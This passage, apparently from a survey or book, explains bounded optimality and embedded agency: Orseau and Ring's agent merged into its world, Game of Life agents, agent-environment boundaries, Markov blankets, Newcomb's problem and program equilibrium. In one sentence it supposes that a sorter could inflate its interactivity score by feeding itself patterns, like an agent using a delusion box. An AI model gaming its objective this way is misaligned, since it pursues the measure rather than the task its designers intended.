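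$$V(\pi\pi'_{\prec t}\pi_t) = \sum_{\pi'_t} \rho'(\pi'_t \mid \pi\pi'_{\prec t}\pi_t) \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid \pi\pi'_{1:t})\,[\gamma_t u(\pi\pi'_{1:t}\pi_{t+1}) + V(\pi\pi'_{1:t}\pi_{t+1})]$$

2. Multiply the two probabilities. The candidate and the next policy are now two events in the same world, one after the other, so a single distribution $\rho''$ can give the probability of the pair.

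3. Treat the pair as one step. Orseau and Ring "loosely" rename the pair $\pi'_t\pi_{t+1}$ as the next policy and go back to writing $\rho$ for the combined distribution. This gives their equation 8:

$$V(\pi_{\prec t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{\prec t})\,[\gamma_t u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})]$$

The value of a history is a sum over every state the agent could be in next. Each term multiplies the probability of that state by the sum of its weighted utility and the value of the history extended to include it. The equation describes a sequence of agent states and the probability of each next one, without any actions, observations or candidates.

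The merger adds a new way for the overheating sorter to fail. Program F was worth about 9.9 over 100 letters, with a 5% chance after each one that heat would ruin its memory. Suppose the processor, now inside the world, also makes a fatal arithmetic error on 2% of letters, which an outside device never does. The probability that F survives a letter is now 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931, and its value falls to about 7.2.

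The same change covers the Heating Up game, a puzzle from Soares's *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015). A box holds ten prizes. An agent can take one, or it can crack the box and take all ten, but cracking it requires a very large amount of computation. A thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat, so an agent that overheats gets nothing whatever it does. In the 1995 equations, the box can respond to what the agent does and how long it takes, but not to the computation itself. In equation 8, the agent's temperature can be part of the state that $\rho$ carries forward, so the agent can lose the prizes by thinking too hard.

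### Why only a length limit remains

Orseau and Ring's self-rewriting policies had a budget of $\tilde t$ computing steps per interaction and $\tilde l$ bits of memory. Equation 8 needs no time budget, because if a program hasn't finished by the end of a step, the next state contains a half-finished computation and $\rho$ continues from there. The number of instructions that run between two letters depends on the processor, its power supply and its temperature, all of which are part of the world.

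This matters when a program can change its own speed. On the faster chip from the deadline example, $r_3$ earned 0.455 per letter and $r_2$ earned 0.375. Suppose that one run of $r_3$ overheats the chip and permanently slows it to its original speed, where $r_3$ earns only 0.21. Over 100 letters, $r_3$ earns 0.455 + 99 × 0.21 = 21.2, while $r_2$ keeps the chip cool and earns 37.5. A designer who assumed a fixed speed would expect 45.5 from $r_3$ and choose it.

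Orseau and Ring see an advantage in the agent now being able to improve the physical device it runs on as well as its policy. They point out that AIXI and the Gödel machine, as currently defined, can neither predict nor control such effects. A sorter that buys a faster chip no longer needs a specially built larger machine like $M^+$, because buying the chip is another change in the state of the world. The designer still has to know what the new chip would do, but that knowledge now belongs in $\rho$.

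A limit on length has to stay. The distribution $\rho$ gives the probability of each state from the states before it, so it cannot restrict the state that comes first. If a longer starting program can always do a little better, the best one may be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring therefore restrict the search to starting programs of at most $\tilde l$ bits:

$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1)$$

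There are only $2^{\tilde l+1} - 1$ strings of length $\tilde l$ or less, so at least one of them is the best or tied for best. Orseau and Ring interpret $\tilde l$ as the number of bits the programmers are willing to use for the initial policy. The limit applies only at the first step, so a program that starts at one megabyte can grow to fill a data centre if the environment allows it. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard adds that even this limit would be unnecessary in a finite environment.

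Orseau and Ring suggest picturing the environment as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine uses that tape like any other working memory, with no separate device for running the agent and no special channel for communicating with it.

### A patch of cells with a heart

Their other picture is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change together by one rule. They name the Game of Life, in which each cell is either live or dead. A live cell stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next tick.

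The agent starts as a square of cells, $\sqrt{\tilde l}$ on each side, and the designer chooses which cells are live. The cells outside the square may start in any state. The square contains a pattern that Orseau and Ring call the agent's "heart". Utility is 1 at every tick while the heart keeps its shape and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can come in from outside and destroy the heart. The optimal agent is the starting square whose heart survives for the greatest expected number of ticks.

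As an example, let $\tilde l$ be 400, so that the square is 20 cells wide and there are about $10^{120}$ ways to fill it. Let the heart be a two-by-two block of live cells. Each of these cells has three live neighbours, so the block lasts forever if nothing touches it. A seven-cell pattern called the eater absorbs a glider arriving along the right path and then returns to its original shape. If the chance of losing the heart is the same at every tick, the expected survival time is 1 divided by that chance.

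| Starting square (made up) | Chance per tick that a glider destroys the heart | Expected survival in ticks |
|---|---|---|
| Heart alone | 0.01 | 100 |
| Heart and one eater | 0.0075 | 133 |
| Heart and four eaters | 0.004 | 250 |

The ranking works exactly as it does for mail sorters, although the example has no processor, percepts or actions. A glider that hits the square is both the agent's evidence about the outside and an attack on its body. An eater contains no representation of the heart or of the goal of protecting it. As in the 1995 definition, the utility function need not appear in the best program.

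With a larger square, the best pattern might do more than maintain shields. Patterns in the Game of Life can carry out any computation, so a big enough square could contain a computer that detects gliders and moves the heart out of their way. Orseau and Ring say that the agent may need to learn about its surroundings and react to them intelligently if $\tilde l$ is large enough.

A square that uses some of its bits to learn can beat one that doesn't only if $\rho$ covers many possible surroundings. If the designer knew every cell outside the square, the best pattern could place its heart where no glider would ever pass. Soares makes the same point about programs that predict. If a designer scores them on a single known environment, the winners will have that environment written into them.

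### A machine that only writes the program

The 1995 definition can yield the same agent without new equations. Neither Russell and Subramanian nor Orseau and Ring propose the construction that follows, which is an inference from their definitions.

Let the environment contain a blank region that can hold $\tilde l$ bits. For the Game of Life, this is the empty square. For the mail sorter, it is a blank storage chip already connected to a processor, and the processor, the feeder and the room all belong to the environment. Let the set of programs be all strings of at most $\tilde l$ bits. The machine $W$ has two internal states, "start" and "done", and this is everything it does:

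$$W(l, \text{start}, o) = \langle \text{done}, \text{write } l \rangle$$

$$W(l, \text{done}, o) = \langle \text{done}, \text{null} \rangle$$

At time 0, $W$ outputs the action "write $l$". After that it outputs the null action forever and ignores every percept. Given "write $l$", the transition function $f_e$ puts the string $l$ in the blank region. Given the null action, it advances the world one step, such as one tick of the Game of Life.

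$W$ satisfies Definition 3 because it is a fixed interpreter with the right inputs and outputs. Definition 6 selects the string with the best expected consequences if someone writes it into the world and then leaves the world alone. Orseau and Ring's $\pi^*$ is the same string if both definitions use the same utilities and probabilities.

The two definitions can be made to match, except that $W$ uses up one time step to write the string. Russell and Subramanian score the whole history of environment states, and Orseau and Ring let the later states $\pi_t$ include the entire environment, although $\pi_1$ has at most $\tilde l$ bits. The designer can therefore set $U$ to the weighted sum of $u$ over the whole history. Russell and Subramanian's environments are deterministic, with a probability for each, whereas $\rho$ gives probabilities for each next state. Orseau and Ring treat a single random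 environment and a weighted mixture of environments as equivalent, so the designer can choose the $p(E)$ to match $\rho$.

The reduction extends bounded optimality to all the cases that the earlier workarounds covered only in part. The overheating sorters F, F2 and S are now three possible contents of the storage chip, and their values are again 9.9, 42.5 and 40. The designer no longer has to send the memory through the percepts or leave a trace of the heat in it. If a voltage spike or an engineer changes the code, the new code runs because the chip now contains it.

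The price is that the machine has almost nothing left to do.

| | Ordinary machine $M$ | Writing machine $W$ |
|---|---|---|
| What limits the program's length | The memory of $M$ | The size of the blank region |
| What limits its speed | The instructions $M$ executes per step | The laws of the world |
| What limits its working memory | The memory of $M$ | Whatever it can reach in the world |
| Percepts | $M$ passes them to the program | $W$ ignores them |
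| Actions | One at every step | One real action, at time 0 |
| Where the processor is | Outside $E$ | Inside $E$ |

With $W$ as the machine, the standard for programs is also a standard for actions, because choosing the best program means choosing the best first action. $W$ takes no time to compute that action and can write every string in the set equally easily, so the machine no longer separates feasible behaviour from ideal behaviour. A slow or clumsy program scores badly only because of what happens to it in the world.

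The phrase "the same machine, $k$ times faster" also loses its meaning. A faster $W$ writes the same string at time 0, so every program has the same value on $kW$ as on $W$. Asymptotic bounded optimality, which forgives a constant slowdown, then forgives nothing. (A version of $W$ with $k$ times the memory still makes sense, since it would write into a larger region.)

The processor whose speed matters is now inside $E$. Russell and Subramanian mention that one could slow the entire environment by a factor of $k$ instead of speeding up the machine, and call this a less realistic version of the same idea. When the processor is part of the environment, slowing the environment slows the processor too, and events happen in the same order as before. To speed up only the processor, the designer has to change $f_e$ and specify which part of the world is the processor. This is easy for a chip in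 a socket. In the Game of Life, some cells would have to update twice while their neighbours update once, and it is unclear which cells those should be after the processor's pattern has moved or a glider has entered it.

### Does the definition assume too little?

Orseau and Ring say their framework might be a step backward from Russell's for narrow AI, meaning systems built for a particular task, because it hides the loop of percepts and actions and makes it harder to reason about what the agent does. In the deadline example, Russell and Subramanian needed only three running times, three qualities and the distribution of the deadline to find that the best sequence earns 0.25. In equation 8, the running times are consequences of $\rho$, so a designer would in principle have to derive them from the physics of the chip. Orseau and Ring think the loss is worthwhile for general AI, where an agent's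 mortality and its dependence on the world's computing matter more.

They also write that "we greatly lack insight into $\rho$ (i.e., the universe in which we live)". They do know that our universe lets intelligent patterns last a long time, partly because of protective skulls. The ranking depends heavily on facts of this kind. If $\rho$ replaced the whole region with random bits at every step, a chess program and a blank chip would have the same value from the first step onward, so equation 8 would give a designer no reason to prefer either.

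Hibbard considers the framework's few assumptions a strength, since they let it express any way of embedding an agent and any way for the agent to evolve. But he also thinks that having so few assumptions is why the framework "is not the basis of a solution". In his own designs, the agent learns its model of the world from a record of its actions and observations. Equation 8 offers no comparable way to calculate $\rho$, because it merges the observations into the agent and makes no assumptions about them.

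Soares reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of learning. He grants that Orseau and Ring describe the problem humans face when they build an embedded agent. But the humans must supply a $\rho$ that already expresses their beliefs about the world, so he thinks the framework explains little about how an agent could learn about a world that computes it.

Wyeth and Hutter say that the model "seems to capture all problems of embeddedness", but it makes so few assumptions that they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence. They prefer a variant of AIXI that uses a "reflective oracle", an idealised source of answers about machines that can themselves consult it. This lets the variant reason about worlds that contain agents like itself. A known procedure also approximates the variant's choices more closely the longer it runs. Orseau and Ring's optimal agent has no such procedure,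 and nobody knows how to find it. But the variant assumes unlimited computation, whereas the world limits everything Orseau and Ring's agent does. Wyeth and Hutter call this assumption a serious limitation because it leaves unclear how the variant would treat its own improvement.

In *Embedded World-Models*, part of their *Embedded Agency* published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Demski and Garrabrant object that Orseau defines intelligence through a sort of super-intelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside and selects an agent to place in it. An agent inside the world cannot do this. The writing machine makes the objection easy to see, because $W$ acts only once, from outside, and choosing what it writes uses no resources and takes no time.

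### What a defender can reply

The complaint about $\rho$ also applies to the 1995 definition, because the designer has to supply the probabilities there too. A definition can specify a goal without explaining how to reach it. Equation 8 requires the designer to know more, however, because $\rho$ must also describe the inside of the chip.

That burden is lighter if the designer only wants to compare a few programs. For the overheating sorters, the relevant part of $\rho$ is one number, the chance that heat ruins a copy of the memory during one letter. The earlier calculation set it at 5%, but F2, the version with a spare copy, is the best of the three for any value between about 0.1% and 6%. Below that range the spare copy isn't worth the time it takes, and above it the cool, slow program S is best. A designer who knows only that the chance lies in this range can choose correctly with almost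 no knowledge of the universe. This helps only when someone already has a short list of candidates and knows which dangers matter, so it doesn't solve the problem of finding a good program among all strings of $\tilde l$ bits.

It is also possible to fill the gap with a general formula. Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, starts from a universal prior, which considers every program that could generate a sequence of agent states and gives more weight to shorter ones. He then conditions on a single fact, the agent's present state $a$:

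$$\rho := P(\sigma = x* \mid \sigma_N = a)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the whole sequence of the agent's states, $x$ is a possible beginning of it, and $N$ is the unknown position of the present state in the sequence. Leuenberger argues that the present state is the only evidence the formula needs, because it contains all the knowledge available to the agent. He therefore does not need the separate record of observations that Hibbard found missing.

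Suppose that only two programs could have produced the sorter's present state, one 10 bits long and the other 12 bits long. Their weights are $2^{-10}$ and $2^{-12}$, a ratio of 4 to 1, so they get probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the sorter's memory survives the next letter under the shorter program but not under the longer one, the memory's chance of survival is 0.8.

The full formula ranges over all programs, so no computer can evaluate it exactly, and Leuenberger says that finding efficient approximations would take a new direction of research. Using the formula would also change what a designer is ranking, because the evidence is the state itself. A designer who scored each starting program this way would use different probabilities for different programs, whereas Definition 6 uses the same $p(E)$ for all of them.

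Wyeth and Hutter's complaint calls for a different answer, since they doubt that so general a model is useful. A defender can point to what happens when someone adds assumptions. Fallenstein and Soares call the framework a better fit for the real world than the traditional one, partly because a self-improving system may later spread over many computers, with no single part that plays the role of the agent. They then simplify it. Their agent makes one observation $o$ and takes one action $a$, which settles both what it does in the world and what program it will be next. With probability $P'(*)$, the boundary between agent and environment breaks down before the next step. Otherwise the new program $\pi'$ receives an observation $o'$ and acts on it. The expected utility of the action is

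$$EU(o, a) = P'(*)\,EU'_* + \sum_{o'} P'(o')\,EU'(o', \pi'(o'))$$

where $EU'_*$ is the expected utility if the boundary fails. As a made-up example, let a sorter consider switching to the network for typed text, which gets 95% of typed letters right and 40% of handwritten ones. The next letter is typed with probability 0.6 and handwritten with probability 0.35, and with probability 0.05 the sorter's memory fails and it earns nothing. The switch is worth 0.05 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.71.

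In this simplified model, Fallenstein and Soares can state conditions under which an agent can prove that rewriting itself is at least as good as a safe default. One condition is that the agent trusts its successor's proofs, which brings back the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox.

*The World Is Bigger!* also adds assumptions to prove a theorem. It assumes that the agent is an automaton, a simple kind of machine, running inside a universal computer, and proves that such an agent is equivalent to one interacting with a partly hidden world that has infinitely many states. In both cases, the extra assumptions bring back an agent that receives observations and responds to them, after Orseau and Ring had merged the agent into the world.

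## Can the line between agent and world be recovered inside a world that runs the agent?

Orseau and Ring merged the agent into the world, but it can still have a boundary if influence in that world travels only between neighbouring places. Anything that affects a region from far away must then pass through the places next to it, and those places can serve as an interface. Demski and Garrabrant list the lack of a crisp boundary among the difficulties of embedded agents. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski et al., December 2025) proves that some agents have such a boundary if the world's laws are local in this way.

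### A world with local laws

The paper describes the world as a set of cells, each holding one symbol from a finite list. Only finitely many cells hold anything other than a blank, and a transition function $\mathbb{T}$ turns the state of all the cells into their next state. Such a world is a *universal-local environment* if it has two further properties:

- It can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting pattern.
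- The next symbol in a cell depends only on that cell and a finite group of others, called its boundary, and the same rule holds for every cell.

The Game of Life has both properties, and the boundary of each cell is its eight neighbours. Regions have boundaries too. Write $\omega$ for the state of the whole world, $F$ for a finite region, and $b^k(F)$ for the cells around it that can influence it within $k$ ticks. For every region there is a function $\mathbb{T}|_F^k$ such that

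$$\mathbb{T}|_F^k(\omega|_F,\ \omega|_{b^k(F)}) = \mathbb{T}^{(k)}(\omega)|_F$$

The left side is the region's contents $k$ ticks from now, computed using only the region and its surroundings. The right side is what we get by running the whole world for $k$ ticks and then reading off the region. The two sides are always equal.

The surroundings grow with $k$, because more distant cells have time to make a difference. For one tick, the surroundings of the 20-by-20 square that earlier held a heart are the 84 cells that touch it. For two ticks they are 176 cells, and for ten ticks they are 1,200.

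### An agent made of cells

An *embedded automaton* is an agent inside such a world, with input cells $X$, internal cells $\Theta$ and output cells $Y$. In a mail sorter, these would hold the camera image, the program with its memory, and the signal that opens a bin. A function $u$ gives the new contents of the internal cells from the input and the old contents, and a function $\pi$ gives the output from the same two things. The world's own rule evaluates both functions as the ticks go by, without any outside device.

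Proposition 2 has one condition, that for some number of ticks $k$

$$b^k(\Theta) = X$$

If the input cells are exactly the cells that can influence the internal ones within $k$ ticks, the automaton behaves exactly like a policy with a memory that faces a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard reinforcement learning model of a world whose full state is hidden from the agent. The proof uses locality. The future of the internal cells depends only on themselves and on $X$, so $u$ is the world's rule applied $k$ times to one region.

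The paper does not discuss bounded optimality, but its result gives Russell and Subramanian's machine a place in the world. If the contents $\theta$ of the internal cells include both the program and its memory, Definition 3 becomes

$$M(\theta, x) = \langle u(x, \theta),\ \pi(x, \theta) \rangle$$

The interpreter $M$ is now the world's rule applied to one region. The designer's candidates are the ways of filling the internal cells at the start, and the best of them is bounded-optimal. With the writing machine $W$, the candidates were the same, but everything after the writing was just the world following its rule. By Proposition 2, the designer can now describe what happens after the cells are filled as an agent receiving percepts and taking actions.

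The proof still doesn't fully recover the split between agent and environment, because the state of its decision process is the state of the whole world, including the automaton's own cells, and that state already fixes the next action. To find out what a different action would have led to, someone has to overwrite the output cells and run the world from there. A designer with a simulation can do this, but Emmy, who is inside the game, cannot.

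### Limits that follow from the world

In Russell and Subramanian's framework, the designer stipulates the memory and speed of the machine $M$. An embedded automaton's memory and speed follow from the size of the region it occupies and the rule that governs its world.

By Proposition 3, there is always some behaviour that the automaton cannot produce, because its internal cells can take only a limited number of states. A sorter with three internal cells in the Game of Life has eight states. If identical letters keep arriving, it cannot reject exactly every ninth one, because it would need nine states to keep count.

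The paper adds that the world may need several ticks to simulate one step of the automaton. In the Game of Life, for example, influence moves at most one cell per tick, so if the camera image arrives at the left edge of a square and the bin signal leaves from the right edge, the image can't affect the signal until enough ticks have passed for its influence to cross the square.

| Side of the square, in cells | Memory in bits | Fewest ticks from image to bin signal |
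|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 20 | 400 | 20 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 40 |

If each letter must be in its bin within 30 ticks, no program in the largest square can sort letters by their images, although that square can hold the most programs. Under the 1995 definition, a designer could give $M$ the memory of the large square and the speed of the small one.

### Interactivity

*The World Is Bigger!* also proposes an objective for agents that are always smaller than their world. *Interactivity* is the amount by which an agent's past shortens the description of its future:

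$$\text{interactivity} = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$$

The past is the record of the agent's inputs and outputs so far, and the future is the record of its inputs and outputs over a fixed number of steps ahead. $K$ is algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. In the second term, that program can also use the past.

| Sorter (made up) | Bits to describe its next decisions | Bits given its past | Interactivity |
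|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses the same bin | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Follows random noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Follows an intricate rule that its past reveals | 400 | 50 | 350 |

The paper proves that the highest interactivity an agent can reach grows with its capacity, so an agent can always make use of more capacity.

A designer could use interactivity as the utility function in bounded optimality, since the input and output cells are part of the world. Interactivity would be an odd choice for a mail sorter, because it scores the stream of signals rather than the letters in the bins. A sorter could raise its score by feeding itself elaborate patterns, much as an agent could with a delusion box. The paper's experiment uses an agent that observes only its own actions.

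Each action in the experiment is a list of 1,000 numbers, and a neural network, the policy, computes it from the previous action. A separate linear function predicts the agent's future actions. Because algorithmic complexity is generally uncomputable, the experiment uses prediction error in its place:

1. The policy plans ten actions ahead.
2. One copy of the predictor stays frozen over those ten actions, while another copy keeps learning.
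3. Interactivity is the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning copy's. If the totals were 9 and 4, it would be 5.
4. The policy adjusts itself to raise this number, the agent takes one action, and the predictor learns from it.

The experiment compared two policies, a deep linear network and a deep nonlinear network. The linear network has several layers but computes a linear function, apart from a final step that keeps the actions within a fixed range. The nonlinear network also sets negative values to zero between layers. The linear network sustained its interactivity, and its actions resembled a wave whose form kept changing. The nonlinear network's interactivity collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. Making the linear network wider helped slightly, and making it deeper helped a lot. If the predictor stops learning, interactivity is zero because the two copies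 make the same errors.

The networks had at most four layers, but training through ten planned actions effectively stacks up to 40. The paper concedes that the resulting instability could explain part of the gap between the two kinds. The experiment has no grid or surroundings, so it tests the objective but not Propositions 2 and 3. The paper only speculates that an agent with high interactivity could learn other useful behaviour.

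### How long does the line last?

The condition in Proposition 2 is easy to meet, because locality gives every finite region a set of surrounding cells. If a designer counts all 84 cells around the square as input, the condition always holds, whatever the square contains, even if it is blank. A glider that wrecks the program then counts as input, and $u$ correctly describes the result. But $u$ is now whatever the world does to those 400 cells, so the designer can no longer use the condition to tell a working sorter from a ruined one.

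Designers usually want a narrower line. Suppose that four of the 84 cells carry the camera image and the other 80 are meant to stay blank. Strictly, the condition fails because the 80 cells can influence the inside, but the sorter behaves as intended while they stay blank. It stops doing so when a glider enters through one of them and damages the memory, or when an engineer writes new code into the square without going through the camera.

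The line also fails if the sorter grows. If it spreads into a square 30 cells wide, the original 400 cells no longer contain all of it, and the designer has to draw a new line around 900 internal cells, with 124 cells around them.

Definition 6 therefore applies to this machine only until the line breaks, and the program affects how soon that happens. A program that uses part of its square for shields, like the eaters around the heart, can outscore one that scores more per tick but breaks sooner. A designer who assumed the line would always hold would never choose the shields.

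### Does the observer choose the line?

In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) discusses programs that learn to play Atari games. A preprocessing step shrinks the game's high-resolution screen before it reaches the neural network. This step can count as part of either the environment or the agent. The choice doesn't affect what the program does, but it changes the optimal values that the theory assigns to its actions.

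Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations, A and B, and a single action that earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The agent's model predicts 0.5 for both. If the line is drawn so that the agent can't tell A from B, the model is exactly right, and a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of 0.5. If it is drawn so that the agent can tell them apart, the model is off by 0.5 every time, and the theorem guarantees only $0.5 - 2\sqrt{0.25} = -0.5$. The agent has only one action, so it earns an average of 0.5 wherever the line is drawn.

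An extreme choice is to count a simulated game's random-number generator as part of the state that the agent could in principle know. The game is then deterministic, and its optimal policy is the one a player would follow if they knew every chance event in advance.

Bounded optimality is less exposed to this problem than perfect rationality. Jiang notes that the average reward of a fixed policy doesn't depend on where the line is drawn, since anyone can estimate it by running the policy. So if the designer has a fixed list of complete programs, the best one is the same wherever the line is. By contrast, a perfectly rational sorter might get 99% of letters right if the line is drawn so that the agent receives the sharp image, and 93% if it receives a compressed one (both figures are made up).

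This protection ends when moving the line between agent and world changes the list of programs the designer can choose from. If the compression belongs to the program rather than the machine, the designer no longer has to accept it, and a program without compression might be the best one.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the argument to agency itself. On the account they start from, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets any of these conditions depends on a prior choice:

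- They take the example of a person holding a stick from the physicist Niels Bohr, and cite a 2020 essay by Anna Harutyunyan for the point that the boundary could plausibly include the stick or leave it out.
- Whether a causal model identifies a system as the source of its actions depends on which variables the modeller includes.
- A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees", so an observer needs some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
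- A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

Abel and his co-authors describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition and proof to later work.

Proposition 2 is compatible with this argument. Once someone picks the internal cells and a number of ticks, the world's rule determines which cells surround them, and every observer will find the same ones, but the rule doesn't determine which cells to pick. It gives a border to a blank patch as well as to a sorter, so having a border doesn't make a region an agent.

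The best place for the line may also change over time. Gupta, in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can change as an agent gains control and understanding of its environment. For example, if a letter sorter learns to operate its own feeder, the arrival of the next letter changes from an observation into an action.

### The dispute over Markov blankets

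Neuroscientists and philosophers have a similar dispute about Markov blankets. In statistics, a variable's Markov blanket is a set of other variables that, once known, make the rest irrelevant to predicting it. *Answering Schrödinger's question* uses the idea to separate a living system from its surroundings. The blanket consists of sensory and active states. Once these are known, the system's internal states are independent of the external ones.

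*The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) argues that every living system has a Markov blanket, with smaller blankets nested inside larger ones. Even people who treat blankets as real boundaries disagree about which one matters most. Some place the mind's boundary at the skull, while *Multiscale integration* argues that the mind has multiple, nested boundaries.

Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, object that treating a Markov blanket as a physical boundary stretches a statistical tool beyond its purpose. In one of their examples, a burglar or a cat can cause movement in a house, which sets off an alarm. Once you know that something moved, learning that it was the cat tells you nothing more about whether the alarm went off. The movement separates the cat from the alarm in the model, but it isn't a physical boundary around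 either of them.

Bruineberg and his co-authors therefore distinguish "Pearl blankets", tools for reasoning with a model, from "Friston blankets", which mark the physical edge of an agent. They argue that only Friston blankets can determine where an agent ends, and that these need philosophical premises the mathematics doesn't supply. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) reply that the two interpretations lie on a continuum.

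The blanket of the mail sorter's chip depends on which variables the modeller includes. In a model that contains only letters, a camera, a chip and bins, the camera image and the bin signal form the chip's blanket. If the modeller adds the room's temperature, which affects the chip, the temperature belongs to the blanket too.

The Game of Life avoids this difficulty because the cells are the variables and the world's rule connects them. Even there, the ring of cells around a square need not be a Markov blanket, which requires the present inside and outside to be independent given the ring. Suppose a collision once sent one glider into the square and another away from it. The square's contents may now carry information about the departing glider's position, although the ring is blank. The ring guarantees only that nothing farther out can affect the square's next tick, which is all that Proposition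 2 needs.

A designer can compare two lines between agent and world by the rankings they produce. For the overheating sorters, letting heat cross the line moved F from first place to last. The ranking that counts heat is correct, because heat ruins memories in that world. But the designer can check this only by scoring the sorters in the whole world, which drawing a line was supposed to make unnecessary.

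## Does ranking whole programs settle choices that depend on what the program is?

Heat from the chip changed the ranking of the overheating sorters because it affected the world other than through their actions. Information about a program can change its ranking in the same way, because someone who has read the code can respond to what the program will do before it acts.

The classic case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Box A is transparent and holds \$1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either \$1,000,000 or nothing. An agent can take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a predictor reads its program to predict its choice. She puts the million in box B if she expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. Her predictions are right 99% of the time.

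### One box or two?

Under Definition 6, the designer considers two environments, one with box B full and one with it empty, and box B is full with probability $p$.

| Program | Box B full | Box B empty | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 1,000,000 | 0 | $1{,}000{,}000\,p$ |
| Two-boxing | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | $1{,}000{,}000\,p + 1{,}000$ |

The two-boxing program is worth exactly \$1,000 more whatever $p$ is, so it is the better program if both fit on the machine. Causal decision theory, which compares only what an agent's acts would cause, recommends two-boxing for the same reason, which is that nothing the agent does when it chooses can change what is in the box.

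But $p$ can't be the same for both programs if the predictor is any good. As with the sorter whose label influenced which office bought it, the designer needs a probability $p(E \mid l)$ that depends on the program. Box B is full with probability 0.99 for a one-boxing program and 0.01 for a two-boxing one:

$$V(\text{one-boxing}) = 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$$

$$V(\text{two-boxing}) = 0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

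*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives the same figure for the two-boxer. One-boxing does better on average when the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Both calculations rank the same two programs by the same utility, so one-boxing is favoured because the box's contents depend on the program, not because programs are being ranked. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about games between programs. If the programs reveal nothing about themselves to each other, choosing a program is effectively choosing an action.

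The writing machine $W$ includes the dependence without any change to Definition 6. $W$ writes the program into the world at time 0, and the transition function can include a predictor who reads it and then fills or empties the box. On $W$, the one-boxing program is therefore bounded-optimal. But if the predictor filled the box before time 0, by guessing which program the designer would choose, the box's contents belong to the initial state $X_0$. Two-boxing is then worth \$1,000 more again, and the designer is in the position that the agent was in before.

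### A question with a clear meaning

Suppose a program has taken both boxes. It is hard to say what would have happened if the same program, with the same input, had taken one, because it was never going to. It is easier to say what would have happened if the designer had installed a different program, because that could have happened. A designer with enough time could install each program in turn, let the predictor read it, and record the winnings.

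Game theorists had already found it useful to ask which program to select instead of which action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other player with 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1. If they play a fixed number of rounds, defection is still the only equilibrium for players with unlimited computation. Russell and Subramanian cite Neyman's 1985 theorem that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a finite automaton whose number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. They call this essentially a bounded optimality result and credit it to the shift from selecting actions to selecting programs.

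### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows how programs can cooperate in a single round. In its example, two programmers share a computer, and each must decide whether to let the other use some private disk space. Each submits a program to make the decision, and the computer runs both. Because programs are also files, each one can read the other before it decides.

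A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player can gain by replacing only their own. For two players with programs $p_1$ and $p_2$, the condition for the first is

$$U_1(p_1, p_2) \geq U_1(p'_1, p_2) \quad \text{for every program } p'_1$$

and the second has a matching one. Tennenholtz considers a program that cooperates if the other player's program has exactly the same text as its own, and defects otherwise. Two copies of it cooperate and earn 2 each. A player who switches to any other text meets a defector and earns at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch. The idea is older than the name. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) finds the same program in papers by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

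Tennenholtz's second theorem covers every finite game in which players choose once. Each player has a threat point, the highest payoff they can secure when everyone else tries to minimize it. In these games, any combination of strategies that gives every player at least their threat point is the outcome of some program equilibrium. The programs check each other's text and punish any player who has changed theirs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the threat point is 1, so there could also be an equilibrium in which one player defects half the time while the other always cooperates, for average payoffs of 2.5 and 1. Mutual defection is an equilibrium too, so the theorem shows that cooperation can be stable, but not that players will reach it.

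Russell cited Tennenholtz's paper in 2016, when he updated his 1997 case for bounded optimality, and Tennenholtz's idea has a good deal in common with his. Tennenholtz notes that the machine always restricts the set of possible programs. For example, a machine that stores $k$ binary digits can represent the probability of a move only to within $2^{-k}$. His programs contain no loops, and their running time does not affect their payoffs. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* comes closer to bounded optimality because it allows general programs and reduces their payoffs according to how long they compute.

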